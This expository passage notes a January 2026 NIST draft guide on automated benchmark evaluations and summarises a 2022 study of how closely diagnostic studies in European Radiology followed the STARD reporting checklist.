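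In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft guide to automated benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In it, NIST says it expects to produce guidelines for other types of evaluation.

Researchers do not always follow a published checklist. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022), in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, examined 114 diagnostic studies that the journal *European Radiology* published in 2015 and 2019. Only 18 gave the table of test results against true diagnoses, 58 stated whether the patients were a consecutive, random or convenience series, and 68 gave confidence intervals. The average study reported 15.1 of the STARD checklist's 29 items in 2015 and 16.3 in 2019, two years after the journal began encouraging authors to use it.
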